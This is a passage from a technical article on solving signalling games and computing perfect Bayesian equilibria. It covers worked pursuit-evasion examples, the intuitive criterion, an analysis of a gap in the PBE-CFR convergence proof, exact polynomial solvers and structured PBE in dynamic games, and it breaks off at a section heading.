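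With so few moves, the conditions for a PBE are simple. Each type must send its best signal given the receiver's replies, and the receiver's reply to each signal must be optimal given its belief about the sender's type. Bayes' rule determines that belief unless no type sends the signal.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sorts these equilibria by how much the signal reveals. In a *pooling* equilibrium all types send the same signal, so the receiver keeps the prior. In a *separating* equilibrium each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type. Equilibria in between are *semi-separating*. For example, one type may randomize between its own signal and another type's, so that the shared signal changes the receiver's belief without revealing the type.

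This classification suggests a way around the circularity between strategies and beliefs. In the method described in lecture notes by Spiro (2012), one assumes a strategy for the sender, works out the beliefs it implies, and finds the receiver's best replies to those beliefs. One then checks whether any sender type would do better with another signal. If one would, the assumed strategy is not part of an equilibrium, and the process is repeated with the next candidate.

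### The carrier and the decoy

Suppose an evader is the real carrier of a payload with probability 0.4 and a decoy with probability 0.6. It either runs direct or takes a detour that costs it 0.3. The pursuer sees the route and then chases or holds. The carrier wants to get away and the decoy wants to draw the pursuer off. The payoffs, with the evader's first, are these:

| | Direct, pursuer chases | Direct, pursuer holds | Detour, pursuer chases | Detour, pursuer holds |
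|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −0.3, 1 | 0.7, 0 |
| Decoy | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.7, −1 | −0.3, 0 |

If the pursuer believes the evader is the carrier with probability b, chasing has an expected payoff of b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1. The pursuer therefore chases when b is above 1/2, holds when b is below 1/2, and is indifferent when b is exactly 1/2.

The evader has four pure strategies, since each of its two types can take either route:

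| Carrier | Decoy | Pursuer's best reply on path | Who gains by switching route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Hold | Nobody, if the pursuer rarely or never chases after a detour |
| Detour | Detour | Hold | The decoy, from −0.3 to at least 0 |
| Direct | Detour | Chase after direct, hold after detour | The carrier, from 0 to 0.7, and the decoy, from −0.3 to 1 |
| Detour | Direct | Hold after direct, chase after detour | The carrier, from −0.3 to 1, and the decoy, from 0 to 0.7 |

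Separation fails because the two types want opposite responses from the pursuer. Once the routes reveal the types, each type prefers the other's route, and the 0.3 penalty for the detour is too small to deter it. Pooling on the detour fails because the pursuer holds, so the decoy incurs the penalty and gains nothing. On the direct route, it would get at least 0 whatever the pursuer did.

That leaves randomized strategies. Let c be the probability that the pursuer chases after a direct run, and d the probability that it chases after a detour. The carrier will detour only if 0.7 − d ≥ 1 − c, which means c − d ≥ 0.3. The decoy will detour only if d − 0.3 ≥ c, which means d − c ≥ 0.3. Both conditions cannot hold, so at most one type takes the detour, and a detour then reveals the type. If only the carrier takes it, the pursuer always chases after a detour, so d = 1 and c would have to be at least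 1.3. If only the decoy takes it, the pursuer never chases after a detour, so d = 0 and c would have to be −0.3 or less. Neither value is possible for a probability, so both types run direct in every equilibrium.

The pursuer then still believes that the evader is a carrier with probability 0.4, and holds. The carrier gets 1, and the decoy and the pursuer get 0. A pursuer who could tell the types apart would chase only carriers and get 0.4 on average, so the pursuer loses an expected 0.4 by not knowing the evader's type.

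The outcome is unique, but the equilibrium is not, because nothing has yet fixed the pursuer's belief after a detour. The carrier would never switch, since a detour gives it at most 0.7. The decoy would switch if the pursuer chased after a detour with probability above 0.3. After a detour, the pursuer must therefore believe that the evader is the carrier with probability at most 1/2. Below 1/2 the pursuer holds, and at exactly 1/2 it may chase with any probability up to 0.3. Two programs could report beliefs of 0.1 and 0.45 and both be correct. Pooling equilibria commonly allow a range of beliefs like this. In a textbook game from lecture slides at ISEG, the Lisbon business school, a pooling equilibrium holds for every off-path belief up to 2/3.

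Linear programming would also solve this game. The payoff the evader loses by taking the detour depends only on its type and route, so adding that amount to the pursuer's payoff would not change which action the pursuer prefers. The game would then be zero-sum, apart from a constant for the carrier. But the linear program would return only one equilibrium, while checking the cases finds all of them.

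### Two evaders and three signals

*Strategies and equilibrium for two-evader single-pursuer chase games under incomplete information structure* (2026), a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology in *Systems and Control Letters*, studies a *differential game*, in which the players steer continuously through space. Two cooperating evaders try to reach a target area before a single pursuer captures them. They may cover for each other or deceive the pursuer, as drones might when some of them act as decoys. An evader can choose from infinitely many paths, which the paper reduces to three signals.

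A lone pursuer has to decide which evader to chase first. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can matter a lot in a similar game, where two attackers know their own top speeds but the defender does not know them. Suppose the defender stands on the edge of the target area, and one attacker starts 4 km out from the edge and 3 km to the left, so it is 5 km from the defender. Against that attacker alone, the paper's formula gives a critical speed of 4/5 of the defender's, above which the attacker gets through.

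Now the other attacker is in the mirror-image position on the right, and one attacker is slightly faster than the critical speed while the other is slightly slower. The defender catches one attacker if it goes after the slower one first, but catches neither if it goes after the faster one first.

The attackers can hide their speeds by both moving at the lowest top speed the defender thinks possible. This is a form of pooling, because fast and slow types move alike. Wu and colleagues prove that from some starting positions this tactic forces the defender to guess their speeds. A wrong guess loses the defender a capture, and a right guess brings no extra benefit. The attackers take no risk, because they can return to full speed before the slow approach puts them at a disadvantage. However, the model gives only lower bounds for the speeds, not probabilities, so there is no prior to update with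 Bayes' rule. The result is therefore a set of positions that create a dilemma rather than a PBE.

The Harbin paper finds a PBE in two stages. It begins with a Stackelberg game in which the pursuer can capture the evaders in either order. It constructs an *open-loop* strategy for the evaders, which they fix in advance and do not adjust to the pursuer's movements. The paper calls this strategy non-inferior, which usually means that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. It also derives an optimal capture strategy for the pursuer. The solution secures the highest payoff the evaders can guarantee themselves, whichever of them the pursuer captures first.

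In the next stage, evaders have private types. Each can be task-oriented or aiding, and the pursuer does not know which. A task-oriented evader presumably tries to reach the target, while an aiding one helps its partner do so. Using three signals to represent a potentially infinite set of strategies makes the signalling game small enough to fully characterize its PBEs. Simulations illustrate the results of both stages.

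An equilibrium with three signals is also an equilibrium of the original chase if, for each omitted path, the pursuer has a reply that is optimal under some belief and leaves no type better off for having taken that path. In a PBE each type's signal has to be the best of all those available, and the smaller model includes only three. No type takes an omitted path in this equilibrium, so the pursuer may hold any belief after seeing one.

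This can fail in the carrier and decoy game. Suppose the two-route model left out a loop past the pursuer's base. The loop lowers the carrier's payoff by 0.3, as the detour does, but raises a decoy's by 0.2, because a decoy can photograph the base on the way. If both types run direct and the pursuer holds, the decoy gets 0. The loop would give it at least 0.2 whatever the pursuer believed or did, so the decoy would switch to the loop, and pooling on the direct run is no longer an equilibrium.

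The new equilibrium is partly separating. The carrier always runs direct, while the decoy runs direct with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the loop. After a direct run, the pursuer's belief in the carrier is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 1/2, so the pursuer is willing to randomize and chases with probability 0.2. After a loop, the pursuer knows the evader is a decoy and holds. The decoy gets 0.2 on either route. The carrier gets 0.8 from running direct and would get only 0.7 from the loop. The same reasoning as before rules out every other pattern of routes, so omitting one path changes the only equilibrium outcome.

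A modeller can avoid this problem by pairing each omitted path with a signal in the model. This works if, for every reply, the pursuer's payoffs are the same for both and no type gets a higher payoff from the omitted path than from its partner. The pursuer can then treat the omitted path like its partner, and no type gains by using it. Without such a check, a characterization of the three-signal game is a result about that game only. The reduction also compresses a whole chase into one signal and one reply, but a real pursuer can keep revising beliefs as the evaders move.

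### How quickly the cases multiply

A pure strategy for the sender assigns one signal to each type, so with S signals and T types there are S^T pure strategies. To cover randomized strategies too, one has to consider every nonempty set of signals that each type might use, which gives (2^S − 1)^T patterns, including the pure strategies.

| Signals | Types | Pure strategies | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
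| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The receiver's replies multiply the number of cases again. If there are two possible replies, the receiver can choose the first, choose the second or randomize between them after each signal, which gives 3ˢ combinations for s signals.

Each separate case is easy, even when players randomize. The receiver is indifferent between replies a and a′ to signal s when

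Σ π(t) · q(s | t) · [u(t, s, a) − u(t, s, a′)] = 0

The sum runs over the types t, π(t) is the prior, q(s | t) is the probability that type t sends s, and u is the receiver's payoff. Bayes' rule would divide every term by the total probability of s, but that doesn't change whether the sum is zero. The condition is linear because the unknown probabilities q are never multiplied together. The sender's conditions are linear in the probabilities of the receiver's replies, and the conditions on beliefs after unsent signals are also linear, so a linear program can decide each case quickly. The obstacle is the number of cases, and reducing the infinitely many signals to three removes it as long as there are few types.

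We can also skip the cases and let simulated players learn by repeatedly shifting probability toward the actions that currently do better. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tests four such algorithms, including PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. All four reliably found the equilibrium in games with a unique pooling equilibrium that was *strict*, meaning that every type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best reply to each signal. The equilibrium of the two-route chase is strict whenever the belief after a detour is below 1/2.

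Where the only equilibrium was semi-separating, three of the four algorithms failed, and the fourth succeeded only sometimes. The reason may be a kind of cycle that can occur in both the naval example and the chase with the loop. In the chase, if the pursuer chases direct runs too often, more decoys run directly, so the pursuer chases direct runs less and the decoys return to the loop.

Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that two of the standard learning methods converge to any strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. How close they must start depends partly on the probability of the rarest type. When one type is very unlikely, a small change in the sender's strategy can greatly change the receiver's belief, so the proof may cover only a very small region around the equilibrium. Learning is therefore a reasonable way to look for a strict equilibrium, but a game may still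 have an equilibrium if learning fails to converge.

### Choosing among the equilibria that survive

Some games have many equilibrium outcomes even after a complete check. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), the paper in which Cho and Kreps introduced the beer-and-quiche game, proposes several restrictions on off-path beliefs to narrow them down. One of these, the intuitive criterion, applies to one unsent signal at a time. It rules out each type that would get less from that signal than in equilibrium, even with the receiver's most favourable reply that some belief could justify. The receiver must then believe that the signal came from one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if some type would gain from the signal under every best reply to such beliefs.

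In the two-route chase, the carrier gets 1 in equilibrium and at most 0.7 from a detour, so the criterion rules out the carrier as the evader taking the detour. The decoy gets 0 in equilibrium and could get 0.7 from the detour, so the pursuer must conclude that anyone taking it is a decoy, and holds. The decoy would then get −0.3 from the detour, which is worse than 0, so the equilibrium passes. The criterion narrows the acceptable probability that a detouring evader is the carrier from anything between 0 and 1/2 to exactly 0, without changing play on the equilibrium path.

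The criterion has more effect in Spence's model of the job market, which Wolitzky uses to explain it. Suppose workers have a productivity of 1 or 2 with equal probability. Employers see a worker's education and pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. Education s costs a worker s divided by their productivity, so it costs the more productive type less. In a separating equilibrium, the less productive type gets no education and earns 1. The more productive type can get any amount from 1 to 2, because employers may believe that anyone with less has a productivity of 1.

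In the equilibrium where productive workers get an education of 1.8, they end up with 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. An education of 1.1 would leave a less productive worker with at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, which is below 1, so employers must attribute it to a productive worker. A productive worker would therefore switch to it and end up with 2 − 0.55 = 1.45. The same argument rules out every separating equilibrium except the one with the least education, in which productive workers get an education of exactly 1.

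Pooling fails too. If nobody gets an education, everyone earns 1.5. An education level of 0.6 would give the less productive type at most 1.4 but the productive type 1.7, so productive workers would choose it.

With three or more types, this argument no longer works. A signal rules out the lowest type only if that type would not want to send it even when employers respond by paying the highest type's wage. But a middle type who sends such a signal can count only on being paid slightly more than its own productivity, which may not justify the signal's cost. Cho and Kreps showed that a stricter test, *D1*, still selects the least-cost separating equilibrium. It rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the signal under every reply that makes the first type willing to send it.

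Cho and Kreps justified their tests informally with an imagined speech, in which the sender explains why only certain types could have a reason to send the unexpected signal. According to the Stiglitz critique, if players can make such speeches, the speeches should be moves in the game. Wolitzky lists several ways to avoid this problem, including assuming that the receiver observes signals with some noise, so that no observation has probability zero. In the two-route chase, the pursuer's sensor might occasionally report a direct run as a detour, equally often for both types. If both types run direct, Bayes' rule then gives a belief of 0.4 after a reported detour, rather than the 0 that the intuitive criterion requires, but the pursuer holds at either belief.

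## Arbitrary two-player game trees

The Harbin paper made its chase solvable by replacing infinitely many paths with three signals. A general-purpose method must accept any finite tree, whatever information is hidden from the players. Linear programs already handle two-player zero-sum trees, but finding an equilibrium of a general-sum tree is PPAD-hard. Konicki and Chakraborty propose PBE-CFR, an iterative algorithm that runs on both kinds of tree and uses Bonanno's definition of PBE. They state a convergence theorem for zero-sum trees and report experiments on general-sum ones.

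### Ranking histories by plausibility

Bonanno replaces sequences of trembles with a ranking of all the histories in the tree. According to Bonanno's open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a *plausibility order* must satisfy three conditions:

- Adding a move to a history never makes it more plausible.
- At every information set, at least one action leaves plausibility unchanged, and any such action does so for every history in the set.
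- Every outcome of a chance move leaves plausibility unchanged.

An assessment is *AGM-consistent* if there is a plausibility order on histories under which an action has positive probability exactly when it leaves plausibility unchanged, and a history has positive belief exactly when it is among the most plausible in its information set. AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose 1985 theory describes how a rational person revises beliefs after a surprise.

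In Gibbons's three-player game, for example, player 1 ends the game, player 2 would have played L, and weak PBE allows player 3 to believe that player 2 played R. Since player 2's strategy is L, the history "continue, L" is as plausible as "continue", and "continue, R" is less plausible. Player 3 can therefore give positive probability only to L. This rules out the contradictory belief without any probability calculations.

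AGM-consistency determines only which probabilities are zero. To determine the others, Bonanno adds a Bayesian condition. At each level of plausibility, the beliefs must come from a single probability distribution that agrees with the strategies. The textbook illustrates this with a small tree. Player 1 can end the game, play a or play b, and player 1's strategy is to end it. After a, player 2 moves and then player 3, while after b they move in the reverse order. Neither player 2 nor player 3 knows which of them moves first. Player 2 always plays d, while player 3 plays f with probability 1/3 and g with probability 2/3.

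Both a and b are surprises, so the definition allows any odds between them, such as 1 to 3. Those odds determine every other belief. Player 3 assigns 1/4 to "a, d" and 3/4 to "b". Player 2 assigns 1/4 to "a", 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 to "b, f" and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 to "b, g".

After a second unexpected move, the odds can again be chosen freely. In another of the textbook's trees, everyone expects player 1 to end the game. When player 1 does not, they become certain that player 1 played a. Player 2, who has not seen player 1's move, then makes an unexpected move, and everyone becomes certain that player 1 played b instead. Bonanno's PBE allows this reversal, although sequential equilibrium forbids it, as Mailath's example showed, and the textbook also gives optional independence conditions that exclude it.

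For the same reason, Bonanno's definition permits the senseless guess in Guess-the-Ace. The $1,000 offer is a surprise, so player 2 may rank "ace, offer" above "another card, offer" even though player 1 never saw the card. The definition is still stricter than weak PBE and implies subgame perfection.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Konicki and Chakraborty give a procedure for checking each part of the definition. For AGM-consistency, the program ranks histories using the strategies, adds the rankings that the beliefs imply, and rejects the assessment if two rankings conflict. For Bayes' rule, it compares the belief assigned to each history with the probability of reaching that history. For sequential rationality, it tests whether switching to any other action at a single information set would raise the player's expected payoff, and repeats this for every information set.

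The last two procedures are looser than Bonanno's definition. The Bayes check covers only information sets on the path of play, but his definition also requires Bayes' rule after an unexpected move, until the next one. In the tree above, the check would accept player 2 assigning 1/3 to each of the three histories, although player 3 is twice as likely to play g as f. The check for sequential rationality would miss a player who can gain only by changing two decisions together. Whether such a player can exist depends on the beliefs, and this also matters for PBE-CFR.

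### Learning from regret

PBE-CFR adapts *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it than by playing the strategies they actually used. In *regret matching*, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero. If three actions have regrets of 6, 2 and −4, the player next chooses them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

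With regret matching, a player's average regret shrinks toward zero whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. The average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, even if the strategies in individual rounds keep cycling.

CFR applies regret matching separately at each information set, so it never has to list complete plans. It weights the regret at an information set by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead play there if the player tried to reach it. The final average weights each round's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there.

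The In–Out tree shows why the second weighting matters. Suppose the player's plan is "In, then G" in one round and "Out, then B" in the next. Both plans earn 1. The weighted average also earns 1, because it chooses In half the time and always follows it with G, since only the first plan reaches the second decision. An unweighted average would follow In with B half the time and earn only 0.75.

CFR does not generally find a PBE, because its first weighting gives zero weight to the regrets at any information set that the opponent's strategy never leads to. Those regrets stop changing, which may leave the player with a senseless plan there, as in the linear program's solution to Guess-the-Ace.

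### PBE-CFR step by step

PBE-CFR drops both weightings and uses beliefs instead. Its steps are as follows:

1. Give every action at an information set the same probability, and every history in the set the same belief.
2. Go through the whole tree. At each information set, assume that play has arrived there, and use the current beliefs to calculate what each action would earn. Add the difference between this and the current strategy's payoff to the action's total regret.
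3. Use regret matching to choose the next strategies.
4. Build a new plausibility order from these strategies. At information sets that they reach, compute the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Elsewhere, divide the belief equally among the most plausible histories and give the others zero.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, average each action's probability over the rounds, counting every round equally. Compute the final beliefs from the averages as in step 4.

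The average regret for action a at information set I is therefore

R(I, a) = (1/T) Σ [U(μₜ, σₜ with a at I | I) − U(μₜ, σₜ | I)]

Here σₜ and μₜ are the strategies and beliefs in round t, the sum is over rounds, and U is the moving player's expected payoff from I onward. Konicki and Chakraborty call this *believed regret*. Beliefs at an information set add up to 1 even if play never reaches it, so the algorithm keeps learning throughout the tree.

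The running time is O(T·|H|·|A_max|²), where |H| is the number of histories and |A_max| is the largest number of actions at any information set. The square comes from the plausibility order, because at each history the program ranks every action the strategy uses above every unused action. With A actions, there are at most A²/4 such pairs. Plain CFR does not need this step, but both algorithms take time proportional to the size of the tree in each round.

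Dividing beliefs equally is simple, but the result depends on how the modeller draws the tree. If Guess-the-Ace has a branch for each of the 52 cards and player 1 makes no offer, the rule gives the ace of spades the correct probability of 1/52. If the tree has only two branches, "ace of spades" and "any other card", the ace gets 1/2. The rule can also violate Bonanno's Bayesian condition, because it does not use the probabilities of moves that follow a surprise.

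### Gaps in the convergence proof

According to the theorem, PBE-CFR converges to a PBE in every two-player zero-sum game. After T rounds, no player should be able to gain more than Δ|A|/√T at any information set, where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs and |A| is the number of actions at that set. Reducing the error to ε would therefore take at most (Δ|A|/ε)² rounds.

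The proof starts from a correct result, that regret matching makes the average believed regret at each information set shrink at this rate. But it also requires that the average strategies also have low regret, and that low regret at each separate decision rules out gains from changing several decisions together.

For the second step, the proof cites the *one-shot deviation principle* of Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), which states that if no player can gain by changing a single decision, no player can gain by changing several. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) explains that the principle requires some form of consistency between beliefs. Kreps and Wilson's consistency is sufficient, and so are weaker conditions from Hendon and colleagues and from Perea, which connect a player's beliefs at one decision to their beliefs at later ones.

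Graf and colleagues give an example without such a connection, in which each of a player's two decisions is optimal under the belief held there but the plan as a whole is not. At the second decision, the planned action yields 2 under the belief held there, and the alternative yields 0. Under the belief held at the first decision, however, planning the alternative would raise the player's expected payoff from 1 to 2.

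AGM-consistency does not prevent this. Suppose a target is in building A with probability 0.9 and in building B with probability 0.1. A searcher can stop and collect 1.5, or go on and then choose one building to search. Finding the target pays 2 in A and 3 in B, and searching the wrong building pays nothing. The game is zero-sum because an opponent with no decisions to make pays the searcher's winnings. Searching A is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and searching B is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the searcher should go on and search A.

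In another assessment, the searcher stops, but would search B after going on. The searcher's belief in A is 0.9 at the first decision and 0.5 at the second. Bonanno's definition allows this change because going on has probability zero, although the searcher has learned nothing. At the second decision, B is worth 1.5 and A is worth 1, so searching B is optimal. At the first decision, going on and searching B is worth 0.3, so stopping is optimal. This assessment passes all three of Konicki and Chakraborty's checks, but it is not even a Nash equilibrium, because the searcher could gain 0.3 by changing both decisions.

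The published steps of PBE-CFR lead to almost this assessment. In the first round all beliefs and strategies are uniform, so stopping is worth 1.5 and going on is worth 1.25. The regrets favour stopping at the first decision and B at the second. In the second round the searcher stops with certainty. The second decision is then off path, so the uniform rule keeps the belief there at 0.5, and B still looks better. Going on to search B looks worse than stopping, so nothing changes in later rounds.

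The final averages show the problem with the other step. Because the first round is included, the average strategy goes on with a small positive probability, 0.0005 if there are 1,000 rounds. This puts the second decision on path, so Bayes' rule sets the final belief in A to 0.9. But the average strategy still searches B almost always at that decision. The searcher could gain about 1.5 there by switching to A, while the theorem's upper bound on the gain is 0.19. More rounds would not help. Leaving the first round out of the average would produce exactly the assessment above, which has no regret at either decision but is still not an equilibrium.

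The proof treats it as true by definition that the regret of the average strategies is at most the average regret over the rounds. But an expected payoff multiplies beliefs by the probabilities of later actions, and both change between rounds. If a belief and a later action both have probability 1 in the same half of the rounds and 0 in the other half, their product averages 1/2, but the product of their averages is 1/4. CFR's weights deal with this problem for plain Nash equilibrium, but PBE-CFR removes them.

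A partial repair would keep players' own moves from changing their beliefs about what happened earlier. In the search example, the belief in A would stay at 0.9 after the searcher goes on. A would look better from the second round, and the searcher would begin to go on in the ninth round. This restores the connection that the one-shot deviation principle needs, but a general proof would still have to justify the averaging. Until there is one, the linear programs for quasi-perfect equilibrium remain the safer choice for zero-sum trees small enough to solve that way.

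### Tests on general-sum games

The theorem does not cover general-sum games, so the evidence for PBE-CFR in those games is experimental. Konicki and Chakraborty tested it on simplified versions of games based on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In each round, chance draws one of the remaining outcomes, and neither player sees it. Player 1 chooses an action, and player 2 sees that action and replies. The outcome and the two actions determine each player's reward, which was drawn at random between 0 and 10. The larger version starts with five outcomes and lasts four rounds, and the smaller starts with four outcomes and lasts three rounds.

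The tests covered about 1,200 trees from the smaller version and about 800 from the larger. For each solution, the researchers recorded the most that a player could gain by changing one action at one information set. The averages of these worst cases were as follows:

| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
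| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These errors are small compared with the games' total payoffs of around 10, but they level off as the number of rounds grows. If they shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, as the zero-sum bound does, ten times as many rounds would reduce them by 68%. The actual reductions were 30% and 15%. The slower decline could be because the games are general-sum or because of the averaging, and the experiments do not separate the two.

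The measure also covers only one decision at a time, so the searcher who stops and plans to search B would score zero. Neither player in these games has a private type. The hidden information is a chance event that neither player sees, so the accuracy tests provide little evidence of how well PBE-CFR handles signalling.

PBE-CFR usually took longer than plain CFR, but their running times were of the same order of magnitude. Complete runs, including building the test trees, needed only 2 or 3 GB of memory and one processor core.

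### Using PBE to build a model of a game

Some games are too complicated to write down as a tree but can be simulated. An analyst can build a smaller tree from simulated play. Konicki and Chakraborty repeatedly solved the current tree, used deep reinforcement learning to train a good response to that solution for each player, and added the responses to the tree. They compared PBE-CFR with plain CFR for solving the tree. To judge each tree, they computed a Nash equilibrium of it and measured how much the players could gain by deviating from it in the full game.

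In a Goofspiel variant where player 2 does not see player 1's current action, the trees built with PBE mostly did better over five trials per setting. In a bargaining game, two players divided a pool of items over up to five rounds. Each player had private values for the items and a private outside offer, and could truthfully reveal whether that offer was high or low. There was no clear winner over 25 trials. Plain CFR did slightly better when the procedure expanded up to four information sets at a time, and PBE-CFR did slightly better with up to eight.

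Konicki and Chakraborty suggest that beliefs mattered less in bargaining because most information sets in the bargaining trees contained only one history. The Goofspiel trees had more information sets where player 2 was uncertain about what had happened. This explanation is plausible, but they based it on how the trees grew and did not test it separately.

### Solving small games exactly

PBE-CFR returns one approximate solution. For very small games, Graf and colleagues can find every sequential equilibrium exactly, with any number of players and without assuming that the game is zero-sum. They write the whole definition as polynomial equations and inequalities. For sequential rationality, let gain(a) be the amount by which action a would beat the current strategy at its information set, and let β(a) be its probability. Every action must satisfy

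gain(a) ≤ 0 and β(a) · gain(a) = 0

So no action can do better than the current strategy, and every action the player uses must do equally well. Checking one decision at a time is enough here because the remaining equations enforce Kreps and Wilson's consistency, so the one-shot deviation principle applies.

Those remaining equations use a result of Kohlberg and Reny (1997), which replaces the infinite sequence of trembles with finitely many products. In Mailath's example, players 2 and 3 must hold the same belief about whether player 1 trembled to U or to D. If μ₂ and μ₃ are their beliefs, this becomes

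μ₂(U) · μ₃(D) = μ₂(D) · μ₃(U)

The trembles have disappeared, and the equation still makes sense when some of the beliefs are zero.

Finding all these equations can require checking up to 3^M cases, where M is the number of actions, including chance outcomes, plus the number of pairs of histories that share an information set. The two-route chase with a carrier and a decoy has eight player actions, two chance outcomes and two such pairs, so M is 12 and there are up to 531,441 cases. No later belief depends on the pursuer's four replies, so the program can leave them out, which reduces the maximum to 6,561.

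The program then solves the system with *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, a method that describes the solutions as a series of intervals. The user picks a value for the first variable, which determines the interval for the second, and so on. The output therefore shows the full range of off-path beliefs, such as 0 to 1/2 in the chase. The method can also leave some payoffs or chance probabilities as symbols and solve a family of games at once. But its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. The program handles small signalling games, but Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, was still a goal for future work.

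Numerical methods don't need to describe every solution. Turocy's method, implemented in Gambit, approximates a sequential equilibrium, but Graf and colleagues report that numerical instability makes the implementation unreliable. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) derives another polynomial system from optimal play at each separate information set and follows a smooth path of solutions to a sequential equilibrium. This system also makes it easier to find all the sequential equilibria of a small game by hand.

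### Bounding the error in sequential auctions

An approximate solution is more useful if the algorithm can also bound its error. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) does this for auctions with several rounds, where bidders have private information and can bid on combinations of items. The algorithm repeatedly computes best responses, then calculates an upper bound ε on how much any bidder can gain by deviating. It calculates this bound from the immediate loss at each stage, which is how much a bidder could gain by changing only the current bid.

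Immediate losses can bound the total loss. Suppose a bidder in a two-round auction can never gain more than 0.02 by changing one bid. Changing the second bid gains at most 0.02, and then changing the first gains at most another 0.02, so the whole plan is within 0.04 of the best one. This argument requires the bidder's beliefs in the two rounds to be consistent with each other. It would fail in the search example, where both immediate losses are zero but the total loss is 0.3.

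According to Konicki and Chakraborty, the auction algorithm approximates Fudenberg and Tirole's version of PBE. Under that version, a bidder's own bids cannot change their beliefs about rivals. Thoma and colleagues tested the algorithm by reproducing known equilibria from several auctions, including a procurement auction in which a buyer can split a contract between suppliers.

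## Public moves and private types that change over time

PBE-CFR and the linear programs for zero-sum games work through the whole game tree, so their running time grows with the number of histories. If every action is public and the players' types are independent, everyone else holds the same belief about a given player's type, and an algorithm can work with these beliefs instead of the history. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) showed how to solve such games one stage at a time, even when the players signal their types through their actions.

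### One belief for everyone

In this model, N players move simultaneously at each of T stages and then see everyone's actions. Each player also sees their own current type. A player's reward can depend on everyone's types and actions, but players do not learn their rewards until the end, because a reward could reveal someone else's type.

Chance draws the players' initial types independently. If player i has type x and the players take actions a, player i's next type is x′ with probability Qᵢ(x′ | x, a). One player's type can therefore affect another's only through actions, which everyone sees.

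Suppose an intruder controls a user account with probability 0.2. An intruder downloads a large file with probability 0.5, and the legitimate owner does so with probability 0.1. After a download, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an intruder to 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. If an intruder takes over a safe account between stages with probability 0.05, the belief at the start of the next stage is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.05, or about 0.58.

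At any stage, a player knows all the public actions so far and their own past and present types. Vasal and colleagues reduce this information in two steps, the first of which is to drop the past types. The probability of a history is a product with one factor for each player, and each factor contains only that player's types and the public actions. Given the public actions, a player's types are therefore independent of everyone else's. The player can then ignore past types, because they affect future rewards and types only through the current types.

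The other step replaces the public actions with the *public belief* π, which consists of one probability distribution for each player's current type. If the other players choose their actions using only π and their own types, player i needs only π to predict them. Player i then has a best reply that depends only on π and player i's own type. Strategies of this form are called *structured*, and a PBE in structured strategies is a *structured PBE*.

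### Backward over beliefs, forward through the game

The algorithm never asks how the players arrived at a belief. It works backward from the last stage and, for every possible public belief π, looks for a map γᵢ for each player. The map gives γᵢ(a | x), the probability that type x of player i takes action a. At stage t, the maps must satisfy the following condition for every player i and every type xᵢ:

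γᵢ(· | xᵢ) ∈ argmax_g E[ Rᵢ(X, A) + Vᵢ,ₜ₊₁(F(π, γ, A), X′ᵢ) | xᵢ ]

Here g is any probability distribution over player i's actions. In the expectation, player i draws an action from g, the others' types follow π, and their actions follow γ. Rᵢ is the reward at this stage, and X′ᵢ is player i's next type. Vᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the expected total reward from the next stage onward, which the algorithm has already computed. It is zero after the last stage.

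F(π, γ, a) is the public belief after actions a. Its part for player i comes from Bayes' rule:

π′ᵢ(x′) = Σₓ πᵢ(x) γᵢ(aᵢ | x) Qᵢ(x′ | x, a) / Σₓ πᵢ(x) γᵢ(aᵢ | x)

If no type was supposed to take action aᵢ, the denominator is zero. The algorithm then disregards the action and updates the belief only to account for how the type evolves through Qᵢ. Vasal and colleagues note that other rules are possible, such as one based on the intuitive criterion, and that each rule produces its own set of equilibria.

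The backward pass produces a table of maps for every stage and belief. The forward pass starts from the prior and looks up the maps for the first stage. Each player takes the action given for their own type, everyone updates π from the observed actions, and the players look up the next maps. Vasal and colleagues prove that these strategies and beliefs form a PBE that meets Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions. No player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history. The procedure can also find every structured PBE that uses the same rule for updating beliefs after unexpected actions.

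The maps γ appear on both sides of the one-stage condition because they determine both which actions the players take and how the players interpret each action. Strategies and beliefs still depend on each other, but only within a single stage.

The belief update uses γᵢ even when player i considers deviating to g. The other players see only the action, not the probabilities behind it, so they interpret it using the strategy they expect. An update based on g would assume that they knew about the deviation. With the update fixed, player i faces a one-person decision problem with state (π, xᵢ). By dynamic programming, player i gains nothing from using any other information.

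### Two players and a public good

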